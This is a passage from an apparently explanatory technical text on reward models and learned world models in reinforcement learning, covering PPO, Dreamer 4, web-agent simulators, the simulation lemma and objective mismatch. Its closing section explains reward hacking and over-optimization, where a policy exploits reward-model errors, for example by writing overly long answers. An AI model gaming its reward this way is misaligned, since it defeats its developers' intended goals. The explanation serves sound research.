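where r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the policy as it was before step 3. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and training has made each of them 10% more probable. The logarithm is then 9.5, and with β = 0.15 the penalty is 1.4. The best policy under this reward is the π* of the previous section. Nobody can compute it for every possible response, so PPO approaches it by trial and error.

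PPO first estimates the advantage A, which is how much better an action did than a value function predicted. It then maximizes the smaller of

ρA and clip(ρ) A

where ρ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, a good action earns no further credit once it has become 20% more probable, which discourages large jumps based on one batch. At the first update ρ is 1, and the gradient is A ∇ log π, the score-function gradient with a baseline. The reward model is a differentiable network, but PPO uses only the number it outputs.

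### Which half becomes supervised

In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern wrote that preference learning serves to "convert our intractable RL problem into a supervised learning problem". This is true of step 2, where every comparison comes with a correct answer, but not of step 3, where the policy still has to try responses and find out how they score.

The statement makes more sense as a claim about human effort. Gwern could compare about 200 pairs of short tunes in an hour. A million samples, the default length of a run in the code he used, would make 500,000 pairs, which would take 2,500 hours to compare. Training a reward model takes only thousands of human choices, and the model can then score as many samples as the policy produces. Reinforcement learning still uses just as many samples, but people no longer have to compare them all.

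The critic who asked why OpenAI's annotators didn't simply mark bad words also saw two nearly unrelated ideas in the method, linked only by the reward model. One is to train a network to predict human choices, which involves no reinforcement learning. The other is to train a language model on a score for the whole text instead of on the next token, which would work the same way if the score had nothing to do with human preferences.

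This division makes success hard to interpret. When OpenAI's summaries improved, the critic couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from a good reward model and how much from reinforcement learning. The people who had supplied the comparisons also seem to have judged the final summaries, and they were very likely to prefer summaries tuned to their own choices.

### Gwern's music experiment

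Failure can be just as hard to interpret. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Gwern tried to improve a small version of GPT-2 that wrote folk tunes in ABC notation, a text format for music. He ran about 23 rounds of training and rating with code that OpenAI had released. In more than 40 hours of listening, he produced 7,429 ratings, counting each tie twice. A script marked broken or endlessly repetitive tunes as losers, which brought the total to 25,508.

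The policy kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one note or a short phrase. Gwern had lowered the KL coefficient from 0.15 to 0.02 because the stronger penalty seemed to prevent exploration. When he raised it again, training stayed stable for a long time and then collapsed suddenly, instead of declining gradually as before. He stopped one run shortly before he expected it to fail and compared its tunes blind with those of the original model. He preferred the tuned version in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. Chance could explain that gap, so the result shows no improvement but doesn't prove that training made the music worse.

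Gwern mainly blamed the reward model. OpenAI had needed up to 60,000 ratings for some tasks. Its annotators compared different continuations of the same opening, while Gwern compared unrelated tunes, which differ in so many ways that each choice gives little information about why one was better. He also worried that the reward model had learned from the automatic ratings to detect broken notation instead of good music. But he had set the learning rates by intuition and could not rule them out as the cause.

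OpenAI's code gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a period in the expected place, a reasonable rule for English sentences. ABC notation rarely contains periods, so nearly every tune scored −1. A policy that learns only from scores cannot improve when all its attempts earn the same one, so training was impossible until Gwern found the rule and removed it.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

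Unlike a language model that only writes, a policy that plays a video game also needs a model of what its actions do.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a Minecraft policy that did not play the real game until the final test. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its dynamics model predicts the next compressed video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. After training this model, they added a policy that imitates the players and a reward model that predicts when a player completes one of 20 tasks.

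They then froze the dynamics model and improved the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts starting from recorded moments. The algorithm, PMPO, uses only the sign of each advantage. It makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and gives the two groups equal total weight. An advantage of 0.1 counts as much as one of 5, so tasks with large returns don't dominate. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the human-imitating policy, much as in RLHF.

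In 1,000 one-hour games that started with an empty inventory, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A policy fine-tuned from Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model, to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Reinforcement learning improved Dreamer 4's policy most on the hardest items, which suggests that the policy learned something from practice inside the learned model that it had not learned from imitation.

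An experienced player needs about 24,000 actions to complete the diamond task. Dreamer 4 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward that far away would count for essentially nothing. The policy instead attempts a series of smaller tasks, following a fixed sequence of prompts that people wrote in advance, so people did much of the long-term planning.

Dreamer 4 needed at least as much data as its predecessor. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the earlier Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps of its own play, with no human examples, while the recordings for Dreamer 4 contain about 183 million frames. But Dreamer 4 avoids letting a half-trained policy act in the real environment, which matters more for a robot than for a video game.

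The dynamics model may need fewer recorded actions. When trained on all 2,541 hours of video but with key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of them, the model gained more than 80% of the improvement in prediction that the full set of actions provides. This could make ordinary video useful for training, although Hafner and colleagues trained the policy with the full set of actions.

People playing inside Dreamer 4's Minecraft model completed 14 of 16 small tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed only five in a large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change without cause.

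### Simulated websites and tools

For an agent that uses a browser or a terminal, the simulator is usually a language model that generates the next observation. It has to track more than it displays. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may print nothing. If the agent lists the folder twenty steps later, the simulator has to leave the file out of the listing.

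*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presented DreamGym, a simulator that predicts both the next state and the reward. For a shopping site, the state is a list of the items and buttons on the page, without the underlying code. The simulator receives the task, the history and a few similar recorded steps, and writes out its reasoning before it predicts the result. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

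The table gives success rates in the real benchmark environments for a Llama-3.1-8B agent trained with GRPO. WebShop is an online store, ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and WebArena contains working copies of several kinds of website.

| Where the policy trained | Real steps during policy training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
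| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The zero refers only to training the policy, since the simulator had already learned from recorded real sessions. A simulator trained on only 10,000 recorded steps could be used to train a policy that succeeded more than half the time on WebShop.

Chen and colleagues write that DreamGym matches training on real interactions on WebShop and ALFWorld. This slightly overstates the ALFWorld results, where training only in simulation did worse with all three language models and both algorithms tested. They also write that agents trained only in DreamGym exceed 30% success on WebArena, but their results table shows 9.1% to 14.5%. Combining simulated and real training gave the strongest result. On WebShop, it used only 5,000 real steps and beat training on 80,000.

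In *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the simulator describes only how a page changes after an action, because most of the page usually stays the same. A language model applies these changes to get the next page and judges at the end whether the agent completed the task. Imagined rollouts have at most five steps and can start in the middle of a recorded session. The resulting policy succeeded on 31.0% of WebArena tasks, compared with 15.8% for the policy it started from and 26.7% for the best competing method. On live websites, its success rate averaged 35.4%.

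Training needed no new visits to websites, but half of the rollouts were recordings of successful real sessions. When Ding and colleagues used only simulated rollouts, the policy did worse than an agent trained by supervised learning alone. Using about 40% real recordings improved the policy substantially, and raising the share further added little. Training on successful recordings is partly imitation, but the starting policy had already trained on that dataset, so imitation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

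### Simulators that differ from reality on purpose

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a language model that predicts an agent's next observation in seven domains, including web search, terminals and Android phones. The model's training data include more than ten million recorded interactions.

To train search agents, the Qwen Team had the simulator invent worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of consistent but fictional facts about a subject such as the smartphone market of 2029. The agent could not answer from memory because the answers existed only in the simulation. It also could not mistake an invented search result for a fact about the real world, which is a risk when a model imitates a real search engine.

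On WideSearch, a test in which agents fill in tables from the real web, training in these fictional worlds raised the score for individual table entries from 34.0 to 50.3. Training the same model with a live search engine raised it to 45.6. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps. The two runs must also have used different questions, because a live search engine can't answer questions about an invented world.

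Still, the agents' behavior suggests that simulation helped by training them to read more full pages. The Qwen Team had instructed the simulator never to put a full answer in a search snippet, and agents trained this way went from opening about 2.5 full pages per task to opening 4. Agents trained on the live engine dropped to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information.

Such instructions also mattered for tool use. Without them, simulated training lowered the success rate on Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 software applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the instructions described the hidden state of the tools and added problems such as failed requests and incomplete results, the rate rose to 36.1%.

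An older experiment took this idea much further. In *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022) trained their simulator to produce policies that did well in the real environment, not to predict anything. In each round, they trained a new policy in each of 16 random variations of the simulator, tested those policies in the real environment, and shifted the simulator toward the variations that had produced the best ones. On pole balancing, 50 rounds were often enough, or about 8,000 real test episodes. This took more real interaction than training one policy directly, but later policies needed none and learned 30% to 65% faster than in the real environment.

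These results support DreamGym's premise that a training environment need not be perfectly realistic. But both kinds of deliberate distortion require testing the policy in the real environment afterward, since a harmful distortion could look just as good in the simulator.

Qwen-AgentWorld also complicates the idea that training the simulator is a supervised problem, because it first trains the simulator on recorded observations and then improves it with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge and from fixed rules. Next-token training penalizes every difference from the recording, even in details that nobody could predict, such as a process number. A judge can ignore those details and check whether the command should have failed.

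### Predicting the results of experiments

A simulator can save the most time when each real trial is slow. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses one to train agents that write machine learning code, where evaluating a solution means running it. A language model reads the task and the solution and predicts the outcome, and the system takes a score from that prediction. GRPO then runs unchanged on the predicted scores.

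GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, so an error that is the same for every solution in the group cancels out. If the model scores every solution 0.2 too high, the average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. But if it scores only solutions with long explanations too high, the policy learns to write long explanations.

The remedy is to run some of the solutions. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the system above uses real executions at every training step to fit a monotone mapping from predicted to actual scores. The mapping can correct the sizes of the gaps between solutions, but it preserves their order, so it can't fix a pair that the model ranked in the wrong order. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* instead gives its predictor a record of real experiments as input, and keeps adding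 the outcomes of a few of the policy's top-rated proposals. These outcomes can change the ranking, and they come from the kind of solution the policy currently produces.

### What cheap trials change

A simulator can run thousands of trials at once at low cost, and it can repeat them. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so each attempt should start from the same state. A real website may not return to its earlier state after an agent buys the last item in stock, but a simulator can start again from exactly the same page. A mistaken purchase in the simulator also spends no real money.

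More trials reduce the noise in the score-function gradient and make it more likely that a batch contains a success. But the estimator is the same, and the policy still gets only one score for a whole session.

Exploration also remains a problem. If the policy never tries the right action, it can't learn that the action works, even in a perfect simulator. DreamGym reduces this problem by generating new variations of tasks whose rewards have high variance across several attempts. The variance is zero if all the attempts succeed or all fail, and highest if half succeed. Without this step, the success rate fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena.

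The developer still has to tune the learning rate and the KL penalty, and a learned simulator adds other settings, such as rollout length. In DynaWeb, rollouts of four or five steps worked best. Shorter ones ended before the agent could finish anything, and longer ones accumulated the simulator's errors.

One way to avoid this tuning is to use the simulator only to produce training examples. *WebWorld* (2026) had an agent attempt web tasks in a simulator, kept 8,000 successful sessions, and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on them, for a reported gain of 10.9% on WebArena. This is the filtered imitation described in the previous section, with samples drawn from a simulator.

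### Why practitioners leave the gradient unused

Despite Gwern's objection to treating a reward model as a black box, there are practical reasons to do so.

Probably most important, a simulator with the same inputs and outputs as the real environment can replace it without changes to the training code. The developer can also switch back to the real environment, as DreamGym did for the last 5,000 steps. A method that depends on the simulator's gradients would need a different algorithm for that stage, because a real website doesn't provide gradients.

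Text is another obstacle because DreamGym and Qwen-AgentWorld generate reasoning before each observation, so a gradient would have to pass through many sampled tokens at every step. As in GRADE, this would require approximate gradients and a shared vocabulary. If the simulator is a commercial model accessed over the internet, its gradients usually aren't available.

In games, the difficulty more often comes from long rollouts and discrete actions. The third version of Dreamer had already stopped using the dynamics model's gradient, even for continuous control. Dreamer 4's actions are key presses and categories of mouse movement, and its model runs a large network four times for every frame. Differentiating through a long rollout would take a lot of computation even if the gradient were accurate.

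These reasons are weaker when the output is continuous and the model is available, as in image generation, where reward gradients saved a lot of computation.

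## How accurate the model must be

No single accuracy figure shows that a learned model is good enough. A model that is adequate for choosing among three steering angles can be useless for a plan of a thousand steps. A policy can learn from a model's predictions much as it would from correct answers if five conditions hold, and a developer can check each of them:

1. The inputs determine the outcome well enough. Adding older observations or other recorded variables to the inputs should barely improve the predictions on new data.
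2. The data cover the actions that the policy will consider. The training set should contain examples close to what the policy now prefers to do.
3. Errors stay small over the horizon. Predicted rollouts should stay close to real ones with the same starting state and actions, for as many steps as the training uses.
4. The ranking or the gradient of the predicted reward is right where the training uses it. If the model prefers one of the policy's current outputs to another, the true reward should usually agree.
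5. The environment does not change faster than the developer retrains the model. Errors on this week's data should be no larger than on last month's.

The inputs must satisfy a looser version of the *Markov property*. A state has this property if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history (Ahilan, 2023, *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*). Observations generally lack it, so Weiner and Geise gave their flow model several sets of sensor readings instead of one.

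### How one-step errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in the real environment. It measures the model's error by *total variation distance*, the fraction of probability that must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. If the true chance of rain is 30% and the model predicts 31%, the distance is 0.01.

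Suppose that each reward r(s) lies between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts rewards perfectly. With a discount factor of γ, no policy can earn more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Let V(s) be a policy's true value from state s and V̂(s) its value in the model. Each is the current reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Ê[V̂(s′)]

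where E averages over the true next states and Ê over the predicted ones. Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract γ Ê[V(s′)]:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ (E[V(s′)] − Ê[V(s′)]) + γ Ê[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first term compares two averages of the same values. If the distributions are at most ε apart, the averages differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), because moving a fraction ε of the probability can change each moved part by at most the full range of values. The second term is at most γD, where D is the largest value error in any state. Therefore D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, which gives

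D ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, a dynamics error of 0.001 per step, measured in total variation distance, allows a value error of up to 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001, or 9.9, on a scale whose maximum is 100. An error of 0.001 in the predicted reward at every step would add only 0.1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly treats reward errors as much less severe than dynamics errors. The effect of a dynamics error also grows quickly with the horizon. At γ = 0.9, the same dynamics error allows a value error of up to 0.09 on a scale of 10, which is less than 1% of the maximum, compared with nearly 10% at γ = 0.99.

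Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof overcounts. It lets the model misplace a new fraction ε of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced nearly all of it. Counting only the probability that is still in the right place gives a smaller limit:

| Total variation distance per step | Usual limit on the value error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
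|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |

Both columns assume γ = 0.99. The last entry in the middle column is nearly twice the largest error that is possible at all.

Even the smaller limit describes a worst case, and Lobel and Parr construct an environment that reaches it. In the real environment, a state pays a reward of 1 forever. In the model, each step has a small chance of leading to a state that pays nothing and has no exit. Every error therefore lowers the predicted value as much as possible, and no later step can undo it. If the model's mistaken state led back to the good one after a single step, an error of 0.001 per step would change the value by about 0.1 instead of 9.

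Total variation is also a harsh measure for continuous quantities. If a robot's hand always stops at 30.0 centimeters and the model always predicts 30.1, the two distributions do not overlap, so the distance is 1, the same as if the model predicted 3 meters. For such cases, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends distances that depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

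Developers usually care more about which policy to choose than about the value of any one policy. The model may overestimate the value of the policy that scores best in it and underestimate the value of the truly best policy. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy's true value is below the best policy's by at most twice the value error, or about 18 points in the example with a distance of 0.001.

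The derivation above used the largest error in any state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy reaches inside the model. A large error where the policy never goes therefore does no harm, but it matters as soon as training sends the policy there.

### Accurate predictions and poor control

A low average error does not guarantee a useful slope. Suppose the true reward for an action a between 0 and 1 is a itself, and the model predicts a + 0.01 sin(1000a). The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000a), which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign for about 47% of actions. A policy with widely spread actions would average out these ripples, but a deterministic policy would stop at the nearest small peak. Over many steps, the multiplied derivatives can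 also grow extremely large while the predicted values stay reasonable.

Methods that ignore the slope can fail too. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a planner that tests action sequences in a learned dynamics model. The model is trained to maximize the likelihood of the recorded next states, while the planner maximizes reward. The paper calls this difference *objective mismatch*.

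"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared prediction accuracy with control performance for 1,000 models of a cart with a pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. On data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data spread across the whole state space, likelihood and reward had no clear relationship. As individual cart-pole models trained, control could get worse while the error on held-out data was still falling. Stopping when the prediction error is lowest, which is normal practice in supervised learning, can therefore select a model that controls worse than an earlier one.

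They then tampered with one good cart-pole model. An optimizer searched for changes to the last layer, about 1% of the weights, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same except for one peak, where a small error was enough to cause the drop. Because this was a deliberate attack, it shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. The survey of thousands of ordinary models is better evidence of their frequency.

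As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near an expert's trajectory, which helped when data were scarce. But training only on points very close to that trajectory made control worse, because the controller sometimes strayed from it and the model had not learned what happens there. The method also requires the developer to already have a good trajectory, which is usually what they are trying to find.

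*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the model and the policy on one shared objective, so improving either raises a lower bound on the real return. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys this and other proposals and still treats the best way to train the model as an open question.

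### Wrong models that are good enough

A model can also be wrong about almost everything and still be useful. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the images badly, but if the static doesn't affect the reward, every policy has the same value in the simulator as in the room.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a definition. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. Two models are *value equivalent* for these sets if, in every state, they agree on

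E[r + γ v(s′)]

for every policy and every function in the sets. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth 6. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, has a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible. Yet for this value function it is value equivalent to the truth, and planning with it gives the same answer.

The equivalence can fail if the values change. If a new goal makes the three states worth 0, 6 and 5, the true average is 3, but the model still predicts 5. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models. In an environment with 100 states, only the true model matches the environment for every action and 100 linearly independent value functions. Thrun's planner could switch to a new objective because its model predicted the ball and the arm. A model fitted only to the values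 of the old objective might not have allowed that.

Grimm and colleagues tested whether this is useful by collecting data with random actions and fitting two kinds of model with the same limited capacity. One maximized the likelihood of the next state, and the other minimized errors in the expression above. They planned with each model and ran the resulting policy in the real environment. The second kind, the value-equivalent models, led to better policies in a four-room maze and in a game of catching a falling object, especially when capacity was tightest. They also did better on cart-pole with neural networks. A small model has to leave out some details, and the likelihood loss doesn't distinguish those that affect the reward from those that don't. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle explains MuZero, whose hidden states only need to support predictions of reward, value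 and moves.

When a controller learns from derivatives, even their sizes may matter little. Shannon, in *Partial, Noisy and Qualitative Models for Adaptive Critic Based Neurocontrol*, damaged the derivatives of a known system in several ways and trained controllers with them. One task was to make a nonlinear system with two controls follow a changing target:

| Derivatives used in training | Tracking error |
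|---|---|
| Exact | 0.30 |
| Each multiplied by a random number between 0 and 2 | 0.37 |
| Only the signs, with small derivatives set to zero | 0.38 |
| Only the signs | 0.40 |
| A random number between −1 and 1 added to each | 0.53 |
| Random numbers added with a consistent bias | 0.60 to 0.75 |

Additive noise did more harm, probably because it can change a derivative's sign, which multiplying by a positive number never does. On cart-pole, even a small amount could make training fail. Most of the noise in these experiments averaged out over time, but a learned model's errors often don't, so the row with a consistent bias may be the closest to a typical learned model.

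### What a reward model must get right

The accuracy that a reward model needs depends on how the training uses it:

| Use of the reward model | What has to be right | An error that does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the predicted reward | The direction of the slope at the policy's current actions | The same amount added to every score |
| Imitating the best of n outputs | Which output ranks first | Any distortion that keeps the order |
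| Soft labels | The differences between outputs | The same amount added to every score |
| Reinforcement learning with a baseline | The differences between sampled outputs, which must be large enough to learn from | The same amount added to every score |

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if its scores hardly vary among the outputs that the policy produces.

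Suppose a policy writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.501 and 0.500. Both rank the answers correctly, but the average score-function gradient is proportional to the gap between the scores, so it is 1,000 times smaller with the second model. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would fix this example, but it would be unsafe if the same model scored gibberish at −10, because a rare gibberish answer would then score −10,000 and dominate the update. A KL penalty can also cancel the effect of such a small gap. According to the paper, a less accurate model that separates the outputs more widely can raise the true reward faster, although the true reward may later start to fall.

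Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may clearly separate the outputs of a weak policy but give nearly equal scores to the outputs of a stronger one. A single test score therefore can't rank reward models for every policy.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyzes where a reward model has to be accurate. It studies a policy whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the predicted reward, as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The exponential shifts probability toward outputs with high predicted reward, so errors on those outputs matter more than errors elsewhere.

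Suppose, for example, that a reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs, all of which have a reward of 0. The other 0.1% have a true reward of −1, but the model scores them 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.004. The new policy produces the bad outputs 0.3% of the time with β = 1, 13% with β = 0.2, and 96% with β = 0.1.

For a simplified setting, Higuchi and colleagues prove that the true reward lost through errors in the reward model is at most

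(2M/β) × C × e

Here M is the largest absolute value of the true reward, and e is the typical prediction error on data weighted toward high rewards, after removing any constant offset. The coverage term C is large if the weighted data contain few examples of outputs from the target policy or from policies on the path between it and the one the learned reward gives.

Lowering β moves the policy closer to concentrating on the best outputs, but it also makes the reward model's errors more harmful. The analysis therefore gives a range of acceptable values, which widens as the reward model improves. It also supports using a larger β early in training, because a few misleading examples with high rewards can otherwise dominate what the network learns before it has found which features of an output matter.

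The theory covers Gaussian inputs and a reward that depends on only one direction in them, so a developer can't use it to choose β for a language model. It does give the developer a reason to also measure the reward model's accuracy on outputs that the model scores highly, because an average over the old policy's outputs can hide the errors that matter.

### When the log contains only successes

Many developers have to start with data that someone else collected. Suppose a company wants to train a policy to maintain its servers. Its log contains 500 restarts, all successful. The technicians restarted a server only after a colleague phoned to confirm that the backup was complete. The log includes the servers' readings but not these calls.

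A model trained on this log will predict success for every restart, and a test on a held-out part of the log will find no errors. But if a backup is complete only 40% of the time, regardless of the readings, a policy that restarts servers on its own will fail 60% of the time. This is *confounding*, in which a variable missing from the data affects both the choice of action and its result, as it did for the phone user who climbed the hill only at night. The model predicts what happens when technicians choose to restart a server, but evaluating the policy requires predicting what happens when the policy makes that choice.

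If the log recorded whether a backup was running, the same 500 restarts would have a coverage problem instead. The log would contain no restarts during a backup, and a simple count would reveal this. In the confounded log, restarts appear with every kind of reading, so the coverage looks complete.

Twenty restarts of test servers at random times would expose the problem, since about twelve would fail. Random choice works because it breaks the link between the action and the missing variable. Letting the new policy act also helps, because the data then show the effects of its own interventions. *Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right actions, and the learner trains on all the labels so far.

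### Why the new policy has to collect data

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended DAgger to learned dynamics models. They began with the simplest procedure, which collects one batch of data, fits a model and finds the best policy in it. Compared with any other policy, the extra cost of the resulting policy is at most

planning error + ½ (c_new + c_other) × H × ε

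Here ε is the model's average error on the training data, and H contains the same factor γ/(1 − γ)² as the simulation lemma. Each c is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a policy reaches the pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, its c is at least 200.

A large c_other is unavoidable, because nobody can expect to match a policy whose actions the data rarely contain. The more serious problem is c_new, which is unknown before training and can be arbitrarily large. It is likely to be large in practice, because the model may underestimate costs where it has little data, and the policy will then go there.

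Ross and Bagnell remove c_new from the bound by collecting data in rounds. In each round, half of the new examples come from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's runs, and half from the current policy. The next model trains on all the data so far. A model with average error ε on such a mixture has an average error of at most 2ε on the policy's half, even if the policy visits unusual states. Each new model leads to a new policy, so the model is always trained on data from earlier policies. A result from online learning, the theory of prediction from a changing stream of data, shows that the average error over many rounds still approaches that of the best single model for all the data.

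The guarantee doesn't require the true dynamics to be among the models the learner can represent. Given enough rounds and good planning, either the method finds a policy about as good as any that the exploration data cover well, or no available model fits the combined data. In the second case, the developer knows to use a better class of models. With a single batch of data, a model can fit well and still produce a bad policy.

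They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The iterative method learned to hover with all three sources of exploration data they tried, while the single-batch method did well with only one source in each version of the task. The iterative method also worked when the controls acted with a delay, even though the linear models could not represent the delay and the current state no longer determined the next one. It eventually hovered better than the expert controller.

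Data from the new policy were not enough on their own. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used expert data in the first round and only the learner's own flights afterward. Its policy improved at first and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further expert data. As the learner's flights accumulate, a model can fit them well while fitting the few expert examples poorly.

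Dann and colleagues propose choosing the new data more actively, by training an extra policy to seek out the situations in which the model is most wrong and collecting real data there. The policy's reward is the model's one-step error. They report that this reduced errors in the regions that matter for control by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Their experiments used small control tasks, and on a real machine, seeking out the situations that the model predicts worst could be dangerous.

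Sometimes the developer cannot run the new policy in the real environment, for example when the only data are old medical records. The factor c_new then stays in the bound, and the policy trained in the model can be arbitrarily worse than the one that produced the records. The developer can limit c_new by keeping the policy close to the recorded behavior, but this also limits how much the policy can improve. Staying close to that behavior does not remove confounding. In the server example, a policy that restarts servers exactly as often as the technicians did, and after the same readings, would still fail 60% of the time. Ruling out confounding requires knowing why people chose their actions, which the records may not show.

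### When the environment changes

A model can meet all the other conditions when it is trained and fail a month later because a motor has worn down or a website's layout has changed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable while an agent has a single fixed task, since the model can specialize in the states the current policy visits. After a change, the agent needs accurate predictions for its new behavior, and a specialized model may not provide them.

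When the environment changes gradually, the developer can use the simulation lemma to set a cautious retraining schedule. At γ = 0.99, keeping the value error below 5 points out of 100 requires a total variation distance of at most about 0.0005 per step. If the model starts out perfect and wear adds 0.0001 to that distance each day, the developer has to retrain it every five days. The real limit will usually be looser, because the lemma assumes the worst case. A fixed schedule doesn't work for sudden changes, so the developer has to compare the model's predictions with new observations continuously.

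Shannon suggests that in a changing system, keeping the model up to date may be harder than improving the controller. This is another reason to prefer a rough model when one is enough. Wear may change the strength of a motor's response from week to week, but it probably won't change which way the motor turns the wheel.

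## Policies that exploit the model's errors

A test on held-out data measures a learned model's average error, but training searches for the outputs with the highest predictions, and the model overrates a disproportionate share of those. *Model exploitation* occurs when the policy finds outputs that score highly under the model but not under the true reward. With reward models, researchers usually call this *reward hacking*. They call it *over-optimization* when the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

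### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a policy writes many equally good answers, each with a true reward of 0. The reward model's scores are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among ten answers averages 1.54, and the highest among 1,000 averages 3.24. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the highest score rises because it belongs to the answer the model overestimates most, and a larger set tends to contain a larger overestimate.

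Real answers differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. If the true rewards also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.58 and an average true reward of 2.29. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, the real share of the predicted gain is

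variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the error)

which is one half here. Comparing more answers still helps, though by less than the scores suggest.

The true reward falls only if the model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly but gives an enormous score to the other one, whose true reward is −2. The last column of the table shows the true reward of the highest-scoring answer in this case.

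| Answers compared | Equally good answers: winner's score | Answers of varying quality: winner's score | Answers of varying quality: winner's true reward | One in 1,000 badly overrated: winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

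The chance that a batch contains at least one overrated answer is 10% for 100 answers and 63% for 1,000. If it does, an overrated answer is always selected. A developer who tested the model on 1,000 random answers might see one example of the error, or none.

Such errors are common where coverage is poor. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer is better. The model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps.

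### An agent that extinguished fireballs

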